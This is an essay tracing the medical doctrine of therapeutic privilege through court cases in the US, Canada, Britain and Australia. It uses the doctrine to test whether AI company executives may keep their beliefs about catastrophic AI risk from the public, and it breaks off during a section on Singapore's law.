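# Therapeutic privilege in medicine and the case for keeping AI risk beliefs from the public

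## What therapeutic privilege is and why it is compared with silence about AI risk

Therapeutic privilege lets a doctor withhold information from a patient when hearing it would seriously harm the patient. British courts call it the therapeutic exception. It is separate from doctor-patient privilege, which protects the confidentiality of what patients tell their doctors. Courts in several countries still recognize therapeutic privilege but rarely accept it as a defense, and the American Medical Association, the main professional body of US doctors, rejected it in 2006.

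Some leaders of AI companies believe that advanced AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Several say so openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Suppose another executive held such a belief but kept it from the public because hearing it would frighten people. Doctors gave a similar reason for generations when they hid cancer diagnoses from patients, so medicine has had a long time to learn that reason's strengths and weaknesses.

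### What the privilege covers

Doctors invoked the privilege in the Hawaii case of Nishi v. Hartwell (1970). An elderly dentist underwent angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. His doctors did not tell him the risks, and the test left him paralyzed. They argued in court that disclosing those risks was not customary, and that they had worried he would be frightened into refusing the test. At the time, Hawaii required an expert witness to say what a reasonable physician would have told him. The dentist had none, so the court dismissed the case. According to *The Therapeutic Exception*, a page on Louisiana State University's health law site, the court also spoke of the doctor's duty to do whatever is best for the patient.

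The worry about fright mixes two claims. One is that fear would injure the dentist, as sudden terror might injure a man with a failing heart. The other is that fear would make him refuse. According to LSU Law, later courts have ruled that the risk of refusal does not justify withholding information. A privilege that covered refusal would let a doctor hide the very risks that might change the patient's mind.

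Therapeutic privilege is an exception to informed consent, which is agreement to a treatment by someone who has heard its risks, benefits and alternatives. A doctor doesn't have to disclose every risk, only material ones, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant when deciding. Informed consent also requires capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and decide about the matter at hand, which the law presumes adults have. A patient too fragile to hear the risks may lack capacity, and LSU Law suggests that a doctor who believes this should consider asking a court whether the patient needs a guardian. If the court appoints one, the guardian can hear the risks and decide, so the doctor has little need for the privilege.

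Such withholding is a form of paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. A doctor who hides a risk to protect the hospital's income is self-serving rather than paternalistic, and cannot claim the privilege. A doctor does not need the privilege when the patient has asked not to know (a waiver), or when the doctor tells the whole truth in steps, at a pace the patient can take (staged disclosure).

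### From Plato to the first consent rulings

The best-known ancient defense of lying by doctors, in Plato's *Republic*, also defends lying by rulers. In Paul Shorey's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates argues that falsehood is useless to gods but useful to men "as a remedy or form of medicine," and that, like other medicines, it should be left to physicians. He then says that the city's rulers, and no one else, may lie to enemies or citizens for the benefit of the state. He adds that a private person who lies to the rulers does something at least as bad as a patient who lies to the doctor.

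In this passage, Plato moves from a doctor who deceives a patient for the patient's good to a ruler who deceives citizens for the good of the state, which may not be good for the citizen who hears the lie. He gives no separate argument there for this step. A little earlier, Socrates also strikes out Homer's lines about the horrors of the underworld, because men who dread death will not fight bravely. This resembles the public-fear reason for silence about AI risk, except that Socrates thinks the frightening tales are false, while an executive who hides a belief thinks it is true.

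Modern medical codes took up the part of Plato's pairing that concerned doctors. Thomas Percival's *Medical Ethics* (1803), which grew out of rules he had written for the Manchester Infirmary, held that a physician should be a "minister of hope and comfort to the sick." The book also has about nine pages on how far a doctor may "violate truth for the supposed benefit of the patient." When the American Medical Association drew up a code in 1847, its committee deliberately kept Percival's wording wherever it fitted.

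The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* told doctors not to be forward with "gloomy prognostications." They should warn the patient's friends of real danger, but the patient only "if absolutely necessary," and then through someone else where possible. The code gave two reasons. A doctor's words or manner, as well as his acts, could shorten a sick person's life, and gloomy forecasts smacked of quackery by "magnifying the importance of his services." Critics of AI companies now make a similar complaint when they call warnings about extinction a kind of marketing.

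The same code that told doctors to keep bad news from patients also said, in its last chapter, that it was their role to "enlighten the public" about quarantine and about measures against epidemic and contagious disease. An executive who cites the rule about patients to justify silence about AI risk has to explain why it fits his case better than the rule about the public. The rule about the public does not settle the matter either, because it concerns measures people can take, and a forecast of disaster alone does not offer any.

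The medical reason for withholding bad news rested largely on stories. In one, from the *Valedictory Address* to Harvard's medical graduates of 1858, a man with tuberculosis insisted on hearing the speaker's opinion and hid a letter in which his own physician had asked the speaker not to give it. He learned that he had tubercles, wept with his wife, and died within six weeks. The speaker was sure that "the naked truth" had helped to kill him early. But he had also found cavities in the man's lungs and "death waiting at the door," so the man may have had only six weeks to live in any case, and a single case can't show whether the truth shortened his life.

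Many doctors lied to patients as well as keeping silent. In 1927 a physician named Collins recommended that his colleagues "cultivate lying as a fine art," a line that *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* quotes as typical of its time. Writers on the subject usually trace the legal term "therapeutic privilege" to Hubert Winston Smith, who had trained in both law and medicine. He used it in a 1946 *Tennessee Law Review* article on withholding the diagnosis from gravely ill patients.

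This was an exception to a duty that took shape only afterward. LSU Law's *Informed Consent* sets out the traditional view that lawsuits over informed consent began in 1957 with *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo had lost the use of his legs after doctors injected a contrast fluid into his aorta, the body's main artery, for an X-ray. The California appeals court said that doctors are liable if they withhold facts a patient needs to give intelligent consent, and that they may not play down known dangers to obtain consent. In the same paragraph, the court allowed doctors some discretion, reasoning that telling an apprehensive patient of every remote risk might lead him to refuse a low-risk operation, and that his apprehension might itself increase the danger through its effects on his body.

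The court reconciled the two by asking for discretion "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent." On a strict reading, the doctor may choose only how to explain the necessary facts and whether to mention others. A looser reading also lets the doctor decide which facts are necessary, based on how anxious the patient seems. In 1960 the Kansas Supreme Court applied the duty to disclose in Natanson v. Kline, which concerned a woman burned by cobalt radiation after a mastectomy. It required doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. In 1972 the court in Canterbury v. Spence replaced that standard with one based on the patient's point of view.

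### How fast doctors changed their minds

In 1672 the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth but concluded that the idea would not catch on, according to *Talking to patients about cancer*, an editorial in the BMJ. It still had not in 1961, when Donald Oken published a survey of 219 Chicago physicians in which 90% said they generally did not tell cancer patients the diagnosis. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites two earlier surveys with similar results. In 1953, 31% of 442 Philadelphia physicians always told patients, and in 1960, 16% of 5,000 physicians always did.

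In *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979) gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. The 38% reply rate is low, and doctors who favored openness may have been more likely to reply. But even if all 435 non-respondents had preferred not to tell, about 37% of the whole group would still have favored telling, compared with roughly one in ten in Oken's Chicago survey. The change is real, though both surveys recorded doctors' stated preferences rather than their behavior.

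It is less clear why doctors changed their minds. Both generations said their policy was based mainly on clinical experience, so doctors had apparently drawn opposite conclusions from the same kind of experience. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors in both periods were acting on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than properly designed studies. An executive is in a similar position if long familiarity with AI risk makes them feel sure that the public could not bear the news.

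Nine in ten doctors in 1961 did not tell patients they had cancer, though a steady majority of the public thought doctors should. Interviewers for the American Cancer Society asked American adults whether a doctor who finds cancer should tell the person, and 63% gave a clear yes in 1948, 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* treats these figures as not so different from the doctors' own attitude, but the two look quite different to me.

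*The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* describes the reversal as part of the standard story of medicine giving up paternalism, but acknowledges that the causes are hard to identify. This story is mostly Western. According to *Disclosing the Truth*, non-disclosure still dominates everyday practice in various other countries.

### The argument

Nobody seems to have applied therapeutic privilege in print to executives who keep their beliefs about AI risk from the public. Two papers cover related questions. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) compares doctors' white lies with lies that an AI system might tell the person it works with. *Breaking Bad News in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Medicine* (2022) examines whether clinicians can justify telling a patient that death is nearly certain.

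Writers on AI safety have discussed this silence without referring to therapeutic privilege. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which its author urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests may have been protecting their credibility more than protecting the official from distress, but they had clearly misjudged what he could bear to hear.

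A commentary in Fortune (2026) comes closer to the argument for withholding beliefs about AI risk to avoid frightening the public. It criticizes the public warnings of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as more likely "to create anxiety than change." But the criticism is that he offered no proof or specific examples, which is a reason to disclose more.

Put together, the medical and the AI literature yield this argument:

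1. A doctor may not withhold a material risk from a patient with capacity merely to spare the patient distress.
2. An executive who hides a belief in catastrophic risk merely to spare the public fear does something relevantly similar.
3. So the executive may not do it either.

The first premise is fairly secure as a statement of current law and professional ethics in the United States and Britain. Because it includes the word "merely," it still allows the privilege where disclosure would do serious harm. A defender of reticence can therefore accept the premise and reply that public fear would go well past distress, into panic or despair. This reply uses the comparison to support silence by claiming the privilege for the executive. The defender then needs evidence of the harm, as a doctor claiming the privilege would.

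The second premise is the doubtful one. A patient comes to a doctor for help, and the doctor needs the patient's consent before treating them. An AI executive hasn't taken the public into their care and doesn't ask for anyone's consent before training a new model. If the doctor's duty to disclose comes from asking for consent, the executive doesn't have that duty. This is an awkward defense, because exposing people to a risk without asking them seems worse than asking them while leaving out some facts. But it means that any duty the executive has to disclose needs a separate justification.

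The information withheld also differs. A surgeon usually knows a complication rate from past operations. In Chester v. Afshar (2004), which *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* discusses, British judges held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% chance of paralysis. The odds of catastrophe that some AI leaders give are many times higher, so on size alone they would count as material. But these odds are not rates, because there are no past cases to count, and well-informed people disagree widely about them. An executive could fairly say that, unlike the surgeon, he was withholding an opinion and not a fact. That defense would be weaker if his opinion rested on test results that only his company had seen.

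The executive's position is weaker than the doctor's in some ways. A doctor who stays silent has examined one patient and formed a view of what that patient can bear. An executive would have to make the same judgment about millions of strangers, most of whom are presumably no more fragile than he is. His company may also benefit if they stay calm, in which case it is unclear whether his silence is for their own good.

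## What a doctor must show before staying silent

Under the first premise of that argument, sparing a patient distress does not justify silence, but the premise does not specify what would. The best-known answer is in *Canterbury v. Spence* (Robinson, 1972), an opinion by a federal appeals judge in Washington. *The ‘therapeutic privilege exception’* (Carr, 2023) shows that judges in Canada, Australia and Britain later drew on Robinson's opinion.

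### A one percent risk of paralysis

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI when he began to have severe pain between his shoulder blades in December 1958. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he would need a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what it involved. His mother, a widow with little money in Cyclone, West Virginia, asked Spence by telephone whether the operation was serious. He replied that it was no more serious than any other and that she did not need to come.

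Spence operated on Canterbury in February 1959. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. A second operation restored some muscle control, but at the 1968 trial he still needed crutches and was incontinent. Spence testified that about one percent of laminectomies lead to paralysis, even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might put them off surgery they needed and might cause psychological reactions that would spoil the result. The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. The appeals court reversed that ruling and ordered a new trial.

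Most American courts that recognized a duty to disclose asked what other doctors customarily told their patients. Robinson doubted that such customs existed. He thought doctors who testified to one might only be giving their own opinions, and that the lack of any custom might be mistaken for a custom of silence. He also objected that letting doctors set the standard gives them a decision that belongs to the patient. So he required doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider material.

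Whether a risk is material depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. The earlier cases Robinson listed did not set a consistent threshold. Courts had required doctors to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss and a 3% chance of death, paralysis or other injury, but one court had excused a doctor who did not mention a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. Courts had also not held doctors liable for failing to mention a 1-in-800,000 chance of aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow.

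The duty to disclose applies even if the patient does not ask. Robinson noted that a patient may be too confused, overawed or ashamed to ask, and may not know which questions matter. He based the duty on the patient's "well-nigh abject" dependence on the doctor for information, and said the duty arises whenever someone must decide whether to undertake a particular treatment.

### Too distraught to decide, or likely to refuse

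Robinson allowed two exceptions. One covers emergencies, when the patient cannot consent and waiting would be more dangerous than treatment. The other is therapeutic privilege. He wrote that some patients become so ill or distraught on hearing a risk that they cannot decide rationally, and that the news may also complicate or hinder treatment or harm them psychologically.

Robinson then ruled out one of the reasons Spence had given. A doctor may not stay silent "simply because divulgence might prompt the patient to forego therapy." He feared that a looser privilege would undo the duty to disclose, and he thought doctors who worry about refusal assume that even normal patients are unstable or perverse.

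Suppose two patients refuse an operation for back pain after hearing that it carries a one percent risk of paralysis. One has thought about it and would rather live with the pain. The other is so terrified that he takes in nothing after the word "paralysis." Only the second might fall under the privilege. A doctor must therefore show that the news would leave the patient unable to decide or cause some other serious harm, not just that the patient would refuse.

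Robinson's phrase about hindering the treatment presumably refers to something like a dangerous rise in blood pressure before surgery. It could also be read to cover a patient's refusal, since that would prevent the operation, but he goes on to reject fear of refusal as a reason for staying silent.

Spence's testimony did not meet this standard. He said that a "tremendous percentage" of people would not have surgery if he told them about the one percent risk, but this only addressed whether patients in general would refuse. Robinson found no evidence that Canterbury's own emotional makeup made concealment medically sound. Spence might have cited the diagnosis of neurosis that Canterbury received after going into a hospital for tests two months before his back pain began. Robinson mentions the diagnosis in a footnote but gives it no weight. A psychiatric label is apparently not enough without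 evidence of how the patient would react to the particular news.

The doctor has to produce that evidence. Robinson reasoned that the doctor is relying on an exception to a general rule and is usually the only person who has the relevant facts. The patient still has to persuade the jury of the basic claim, including that the silence caused the injury. But a doctor who offers no evidence about the particular patient cannot rely on the privilege, and the jury, not the doctor, decides whether his silence was reasonable.

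### The looser wording in Hawaii

Two years earlier, in the case of the paralyzed dentist, Justice Marumoto of the Hawaii Supreme Court had described the privilege much more broadly. He wrote that a doctor may withhold a risk when full disclosure would harm the patient's "total care and best interest." This wording does not require the harm to be serious. Taken literally, it also allows a doctor who believes a test is in the patient's best interest to keep quiet about anything that might scare the patient into refusing it.

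The doctors had a better case than this wording suggests. The dentist, Paul Nishi, had high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and chest pain severe enough to require repeated narcotic injections. His doctors suspected an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the aorta, and wanted an X-ray test to confirm it before sending him to Texas for surgery. Alfred Hartwell, his heart specialist, testified that Nishi was "very frightened about his condition," and that frightening a man with serious heart disease and hypertension creates a new medical problem.

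According to LSU Law, the doctors' reasons for staying silent included a fear that Nishi would refuse the test. But in the testimony Marumoto quotes, Hartwell talks about what fright might do to a sick man. That is close to the reason Robinson later accepted, and Robinson cited the Hawaii decision as one of his authorities for the privilege.

Hartwell's other reason was weaker. He said that Nishi, a dentist, had given thousands of injections and so knew that every injection carries some risk. But Nishi could have known this without knowing that the dye for this test could paralyze him. And if he had already known about the risk of paralysis, telling him could hardly have frightened him.

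Marumoto also let the testimony of the two doctors Nishi had sued establish what a competent doctor would have done, which was the standard for judging them. Abe, dissenting in *Nishi v. Hartwell*, thought the only issue was who had to prove that the silence met a reasonable standard of practice. The majority did not decide who had the burden, because it held that the doctors had met it even if it was theirs.

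Hawaii has since moved closer to Robinson's approach. Its courts now apply a patient-oriented standard of disclosure, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0671-0003 Annotations*. In a later case about antipsychotic medication, they ruled that the trial judge should have let the jury consider an informed-consent claim because the doctor had never properly established the privilege.

### Two patients on antipsychotic drugs

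Doctors rarely win with this defense, but one did in Battersby v Tottman, which the Supreme Court of South Australia decided in 1985. He had prescribed high doses of Melleril, an antipsychotic, to a severely depressed woman without warning her that it could damage her eyes. The drug was helping, and without it she was at serious risk of suicide. According to Carr, she also had a "dreadful fear" of something going wrong with her eyes. The doctor believed that if he warned her, she might develop hysterical symptoms, losing her sight from terror rather than from the drug, or she might stop taking Melleril and probably kill herself.

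She sued over the damage to her sight and lost by two judges to one. Chief Justice King, in the majority, relied on a rule he had stated in a 1983 case. The rule lets a doctor withhold information if he has reasonable grounds to think it might seriously harm the patient's physical or mental health. It may also let him withhold information if the patient's temperament or emotional state would prevent a rational decision based on it.

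Justice Zelling dissented. He held that a patient must make her own decisions, whether or not the doctor thinks she is well enough, unless mental infirmity leaves her unable to weigh the risk. This is a strong objection to the second part of King's rule, which comes close to a finding that the patient lacked capacity. If she did, someone else should have decided for her, but the doctor had not told her relatives about the risk. He also had not arranged regular eye checks, which is harder to excuse than his silence, because a patient who does not know about a side effect cannot watch for it and the doctor who withheld it must do so for her.

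Suing was also difficult for patients in South Australia. In 1988, Mack's *The Impact of the Consent to Medical and Dental Procedures Act 1985* found no reported case there in which a patient had won damages solely for lack of informed consent.

A Texas case about similar drugs had the opposite outcome. Dr. W. Lawrence Campbell prescribed antipsychotics to Milton Barclay, who had schizophrenia, without telling him that they sometimes cause tardive dyskinesia, a condition of involuntary muscle movements. Barclay developed the condition. Campbell put the risk for someone of Barclay's age at less than 0.5%.

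Campbell won at first. A Texas statute excused silence when disclosure was not "medically feasible," and Stephens (1984), writing for the appeals court in *Barclay v. Campbell*, held that a warning was not feasible because it would probably have made Barclay refuse the drugs. A psychiatrist had testified that warning such a patient would be poor practice. Even the neurologist who testified for Barclay had prescribed him antipsychotics and, by Barclay's own account, had not warned him of the side effects.

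The Texas Supreme Court reversed this decision. In *Barclay v. Campbell*, McGee (1986) sympathized with the psychiatrist's dilemma but wrote that the legislature had not meant to take away a person's right to decide "just because his doctor does not believe his patient is reasonable." Despite his illness, Barclay was entitled to hear about the risk if a jury found that it could have influenced a reasonable person. The court rejected Campbell's defense but did not find him liable, and sent the case back for trial.

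Both doctors feared that a seriously ill patient would give up a drug they needed. The Australian doctor could also point to his patient's particular dread and explain how a warning might itself cause symptoms. Campbell's witnesses said that Barclay would refuse or become uncooperative, but neither Texas opinion reports any evidence that hearing about tardive dyskinesia would have injured him. King's rule also took account of the individual patient's emotional state, while the Texas statute referred to a reasonable person.

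The Australian decision is still hard to reconcile with Robinson's limits, because one of the doctor's two reasons for silence was a fear of refusal. The majority accepted this reason because they thought the woman would refuse hysterically, without "calm deliberation." Stephens had said something similar about Barclay but did not persuade the Texas Supreme Court. The doctor's other fear, that the warning itself would make the woman ill, is the stronger ground for the Australian decision.

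### Telling a relative instead

Robinson thought that even when a patient is too fragile to hear a risk, the doctor might have to tell a close relative to get consent. He saw no reason why Spence had kept the risk from Canterbury's mother, especially as Canterbury was legally a minor.

Hartwell said that he had told Nishi's wife, Frances, about the danger, and she said that he had not. Marumoto held that it made no difference, because a doctor owes disclosure to the patient. He reasoned that a duty to tell the wife instead would make sense only if she could refuse the test for her husband, and a wife has no such power over a competent adult. Marumoto accepted that telling the family is considerate, and even "good public relations." In his 1946 article, Hubert Winston Smith had recommended it partly so that relatives could put the patient's financial affairs in order.

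The two judges disagree less than they seem to, because Canterbury was a minor and Nishi was a competent adult. Marumoto is right that a relative who cannot consent for the patient cannot replace him. But a relative who knows the risk can question the doctor, ask for a second opinion and watch for symptoms. Telling a relative also supports the doctor's account of his motives. If he kept quiet only because the patient was fragile, he had no reason to hide the risk from a sturdier relative, so a doctor who told nobody has to explain why.

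### The six conditions

None of these judges wrote out a checklist. But if Robinson's limits replace Marumoto's looser wording, the cases yield a test with six conditions:

1. The doctor has a duty to disclose the information.
2. The harm would come from the disclosure itself.
3. The harm would be grave.
4. The doctor has assessed the harm for this individual patient.
5. Fear that the patient will refuse does not count.
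6. The doctor bears the burden of proof.

Unlike the other five conditions, Condition 1 determines whether the doctor needs the privilege at all. If it fails, he does not, because he had no duty to disclose the risk. For example, a surgeon who leaves out a 1-in-800,000 risk does not have to show that his patient was fragile.

Condition 2 excludes harm that the illness or the treatment would have caused anyway. It also excludes harm that comes only from what the patient decides after hearing the news, so it fits well with condition 5. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, which proposes a limited privilege for Chinese law, makes the same distinction between serious harm from the disclosure and a doctor's prediction that the patient will decline treatment.

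The harm a warning might do to a patient is hard to foresee. Kwok, Ip and Lee (2023), in *The conundrums of the reasonable patient standard in English medical law*, imagine a patient modeled on the woman in the Australian case. They note that the damage would depend on how strongly he reacted to the warning, which his doctor might not be able to predict.

Courts have not said exactly how bad the harm must be to meet condition 3. Robinson required a reaction that was "menacing." In Natanson v. Kline (1960), the Kansas court had in mind a diagnosis that, if disclosed, would seriously jeopardize the recovery of an unstable or severely depressed patient. Nervousness alone does not seem to be enough. In Tai v Saxon (1996), which Carr describes, a doctor had not told his patient that a hysterectomy could leave an abnormal opening between her rectum and vagina. She was extremely nervous and had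 a history of depression, but the Western Australian court rejected the defense.

In a case that illustrates condition 4, English hospitals had kept tissue from dead children without their parents' consent, and argued that telling the parents would have caused distress that could lead to psychiatric harm. *The ill-informed* (Cave, 2017) reports that the judge rejected this defense because nobody appeared to have made that judgment case by case. The parents were not patients, and the hospitals were defending a general practice rather than one doctor's decision. In Australia, the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Report 62* likewise recommended that doctors withhold information on this ground only after a "reasonably careful investigation."

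Condition 5 applies even if the doctor thinks a refusal would be foolish. He can still show that the news would leave the patient unable to decide at all, but he needs evidence beyond the refusal he expects.

Condition 6 was a minority rule when Marumoto wrote. He knew of only two states, Kansas and New Mexico, that made doctors justify their silence, and Kansas did so only when they had disclosed nothing. Robinson's version requires the doctor to offer evidence for the privilege, but not to persuade the jury. A doctor who can cite only his general experience of anxious patients would still fail it, as Spence did.

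## How courts and professional bodies narrowed the privilege

Not all foreign judges who drew on Robinson's opinion adopted his limits on the privilege. The Supreme Court of Canada cited the opinion with approval in Hopp v Lepp and Reibl v Hughes, both decided in 1980, when it set out what doctors must generally disclose, but it wrote little more than a sentence about the privilege itself.

### Canada and the patient who is "unable to cope"

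In Reibl, Chief Justice Laskin wrote that a patient may, because of emotional factors, be "unable to cope with facts relevant to ..." and that the doctor may then be justified in withholding those facts or stating them only in general terms. Laskin did not define "unable to cope," which could mean that the patient cannot decide, that the news would make him ill, or only that he would be very upset. He had no need to define it, because he found no evidence that the patient in Reibl was emotionally fragile. He did approve an article that required a doctor who claims the privilege to support the claim with expert testimony.

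Hopp is even less clear. Somerville's *Therapeutic Privilege* (1984) treats both judgments as discussing the privilege, but Hadskis's *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception* (2018) finds at most a hint of it in Hopp. The passage gives a surgeon "some leeway" in assessing the patient's emotional condition. It adds that a patient who is reluctant to have a necessary operation may need a detailed explanation of why it is necessary. Hadskis's reading seems better because this is advice to tell the patient more.

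In 1981 the Ontario Court of Appeal summarized Reibl in Videto v Kennedy and added that a patient's "apprehension and reluctance to undergo the operation" may justify a surgeon in withholding information. Laskin had not written this. The quoted words probably came from the passage in Hopp, where reluctance was a reason to explain more, but the court made it a reason to explain less, which Robinson had refused to allow. Most later Canadian judgments on the privilege relied on Videto's version.

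Hadskis found ten Canadian cases after Hopp and Reibl that mention the privilege. In one, the court denied that the privilege existed; in seven, the court held that it did not apply to the facts; and in two, the court excused a doctor.

One of the two doctors whose defense succeeded was the anesthetist in Puranen v Thomson (1987). He planned to numb a woman for a Caesarean section with an epidural. The epidural had a 10% chance of failing, in which case she would need a general anesthetic, with a 1-in-1,000 chance that she would be awake and in pain during the operation. She was extremely anxious and had told him that general anesthetics did not "take" on her, so he mentioned neither risk. The epidural failed, and she lay awake under the general anesthetic in excruciating pain, believing that she would die and unable to tell anyone.

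In the other case, Hajgato v London Health Association (1982), a woman had an elective operation to relieve hip pain. Her doctors told her that it might cause an infection, but not that an infection could destroy the joint, as hers did. The court held that her apprehension justified the vaguer warning.

Hadskis objects that both courts let the patient's nervousness affect whether a risk was material, when it should matter only at the next step, where a court asks whether the doctor may withhold a material risk. The Manitoba court could have excused the anesthetist without the privilege, since the two chances he left out multiply to about 1 in 10,000. Hadskis also points out that most people are nervous before an operation, yet neither court asked how likely the news was to harm the patient or how serious the harm would be.

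The one judge who rejected the privilege, Justice Maloney of Ontario, did so in a case where the doctor had a better medical argument. In Meyer Estate v Rogers (1991), a radiologist had injected a patient with a contrast dye that kills between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 100,000 people who receive it. He deliberately did not mention this risk, and the patient died of an allergic reaction. The Canadian Association of Radiologists advised its members not to warn patients about the risk of death, on the theory that anxiety makes a reaction more likely. If the theory was right, a warning could do the kind of harm Robinson had in mind, but the association's advice applied to all patients, not only anxious ones.

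Maloney noted that Laskin had used the word "may" three times in one sentence and that his remarks had not been necessary to decide Reibl. He concluded that Canada had never adopted the privilege, and he thought it should not, because the privilege could "swallow" the duty to disclose. Hadskis shares that worry but disagrees that Canada had never adopted the privilege. Laskin's "may" could mean that the privilege applies only in some cases, and Ontario's appeal court had already accepted the privilege in Videto.

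In Pittman Estate v Bain (1994), unlike most of these cases, the doctor's silence put someone other than the patient at risk. A hospital told a family doctor that a patient had received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The doctor did not tell the patient, partly because the patient was depressed. The patient later died of HIV-related pneumonia, and his wife, who had caught the virus from him, sued. The court rejected the defense because the doctor had not done enough to establish that the patient could not cope with bad news. Because neither spouse knew about the infection, the wife could not protect herself from it.

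Hadskis would keep the privilege but make it very hard to use. He takes his threshold from a 1992 Canadian Supreme Court case about access to medical records, which required a "significant likelihood of a substantial adverse effect" on the patient's health. He adds that the effect must be prolonged, and that the doctor must first try giving the patient more time or emotional support. Doctors could not use the privilege because they feared the patient would refuse treatment, nor could they use it for elective procedures or medical research. He accepts that a case meeting these conditions may never occur.

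### Britain from Sidaway to Montgomery

British doctors once had little need for the privilege, because the ordinary rule already let them stay silent. In Sidaway (1985), most of the Law Lords treated disclosure as part of medical care. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor who did not mention a risk was generally not negligent if a responsible body of other doctors would have done the same. Lord Templeman thought too much information might hinder the patient's recovery. Lord Bridge allowed judges to overrule medical practice where a treatment carried a substantial risk of grave harm, and said doctors must answer direct questions truthfully. Lord Scarman, drawing on Robinson, would have required doctors to disclose material risks unless a warning would harm the patient's health.

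The UK Supreme Court largely adopted Scarman's view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a molecular biology graduate, was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, and they face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis without medical intervention.

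Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She testified that the risk of a grave problem for the baby was very small, and that if doctors raised such dangers with mothers, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section." She did not think this was in the mothers' interests.

During the delivery, the baby's shoulders got stuck. It took McLellan twelve minutes to pull him free, and the lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

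The Scottish courts applied Sidaway and ruled for the health board. They concentrated on the small risk of severe injury to the baby. The chance that a trapped umbilical cord would cause cerebral palsy or death was less than 0.1%. The Supreme Court looked instead at the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, which is an emergency for the mother as well. Delivering the baby can then involve cutting through the joint at the front of her pelvis, as McLellan tried to do. A Caesarean section would have carried an extremely small risk for Montgomery and almost none for the baby.

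Lords Kerr and Reed, who wrote the main judgment, thought Sidaway relied on an outdated view of patients. People could now look up symptoms and side effects online, and the law already required drug companies to supply leaflets, on the assumption that ordinary people could understand them. The judges also saw that under the Bolam test, what patients were told depended on how much respect their doctors thought patients were owed.

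The judges kept the therapeutic exception but did not define it in detail, because the case did not require it. Their formal statement of the law allows a doctor to withhold a risk if he reasonably considers that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health." This is stricter than an earlier passage in the judgment, where they wrote only "detrimental." They added that the exception cannot be the basis of the general rule, and that a doctor may not use it to prevent an informed choice that he thinks is against the patient's interests. Dr McLellan had done this, and the judges thought the exception clearly did not cover her.

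McLellan's reason for staying silent also helped Montgomery win. To get damages, Montgomery had to show that a warning would have changed what happened. The Scottish courts did not believe that she would have chosen a Caesarean section if warned. The Supreme Court did, largely because McLellan had insisted that any diabetic patient would. A doctor who defends silence by saying that a warning would have changed the patient's choice may therefore be proving that the silence caused the injury.

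Lady Hale agreed with the judgment and added that McLellan's view looked like a belief that vaginal birth is morally preferable, rather than a purely medical opinion. If she was right, an appeal to the patient's best interests can conceal the doctor's own values, even from the doctor.

Montgomery therefore mainly removed the general discretion that doctors had under Sidaway, and the exception that remains has hardly ever mattered in court. Koh's *The Trojan Horse of Therapeutic Privilege in Hii Chii Kok* quotes the legal scholar Rachael Mulheron, who found only "one clear instance" of the privilege in English law.

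### Australia and the anxious patient

Australia had dropped the Bolam test for disclosure 23 years earlier. The patient in Rogers v Whitaker (1992), who was already blind in one eye, had asked anxiously about the risks of her treatment, which included blindness in the other eye. In the passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes, the Australian High Court held that telling a patient about risks takes no special medical skill, except where there is a "particular danger" that the information will harm "an unusually nervous, disturbed or volatile patient." The word "unusually" rules out ordinary fear, but the passage sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be.

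The High Court also held that a risk is material if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would attach significance to it, even if most people would not. An anxious question about a risk is good evidence that the patient does. The British judges likewise treated Montgomery's worry about her baby's size as a reason to tell her about shoulder dystocia. In the two Canadian cases where the privilege succeeded, the courts accepted anxiety as a reason to tell the patient less. The Australian and British approach makes more sense for ordinary anxiety, because a patient worried about a danger usually wants to know about it.

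### Singapore's wider version

In *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (2017), the Singapore Court of Appeal followed *Montgomery* on what doctors must disclose but allowed a broader privilege. Under its three-stage test, a court asks what information was material from the patient's point of view, whether the doctor had that information, and whether the doctor was justified in withholding it. The doctor has the burden of showing that withholding it was justified.

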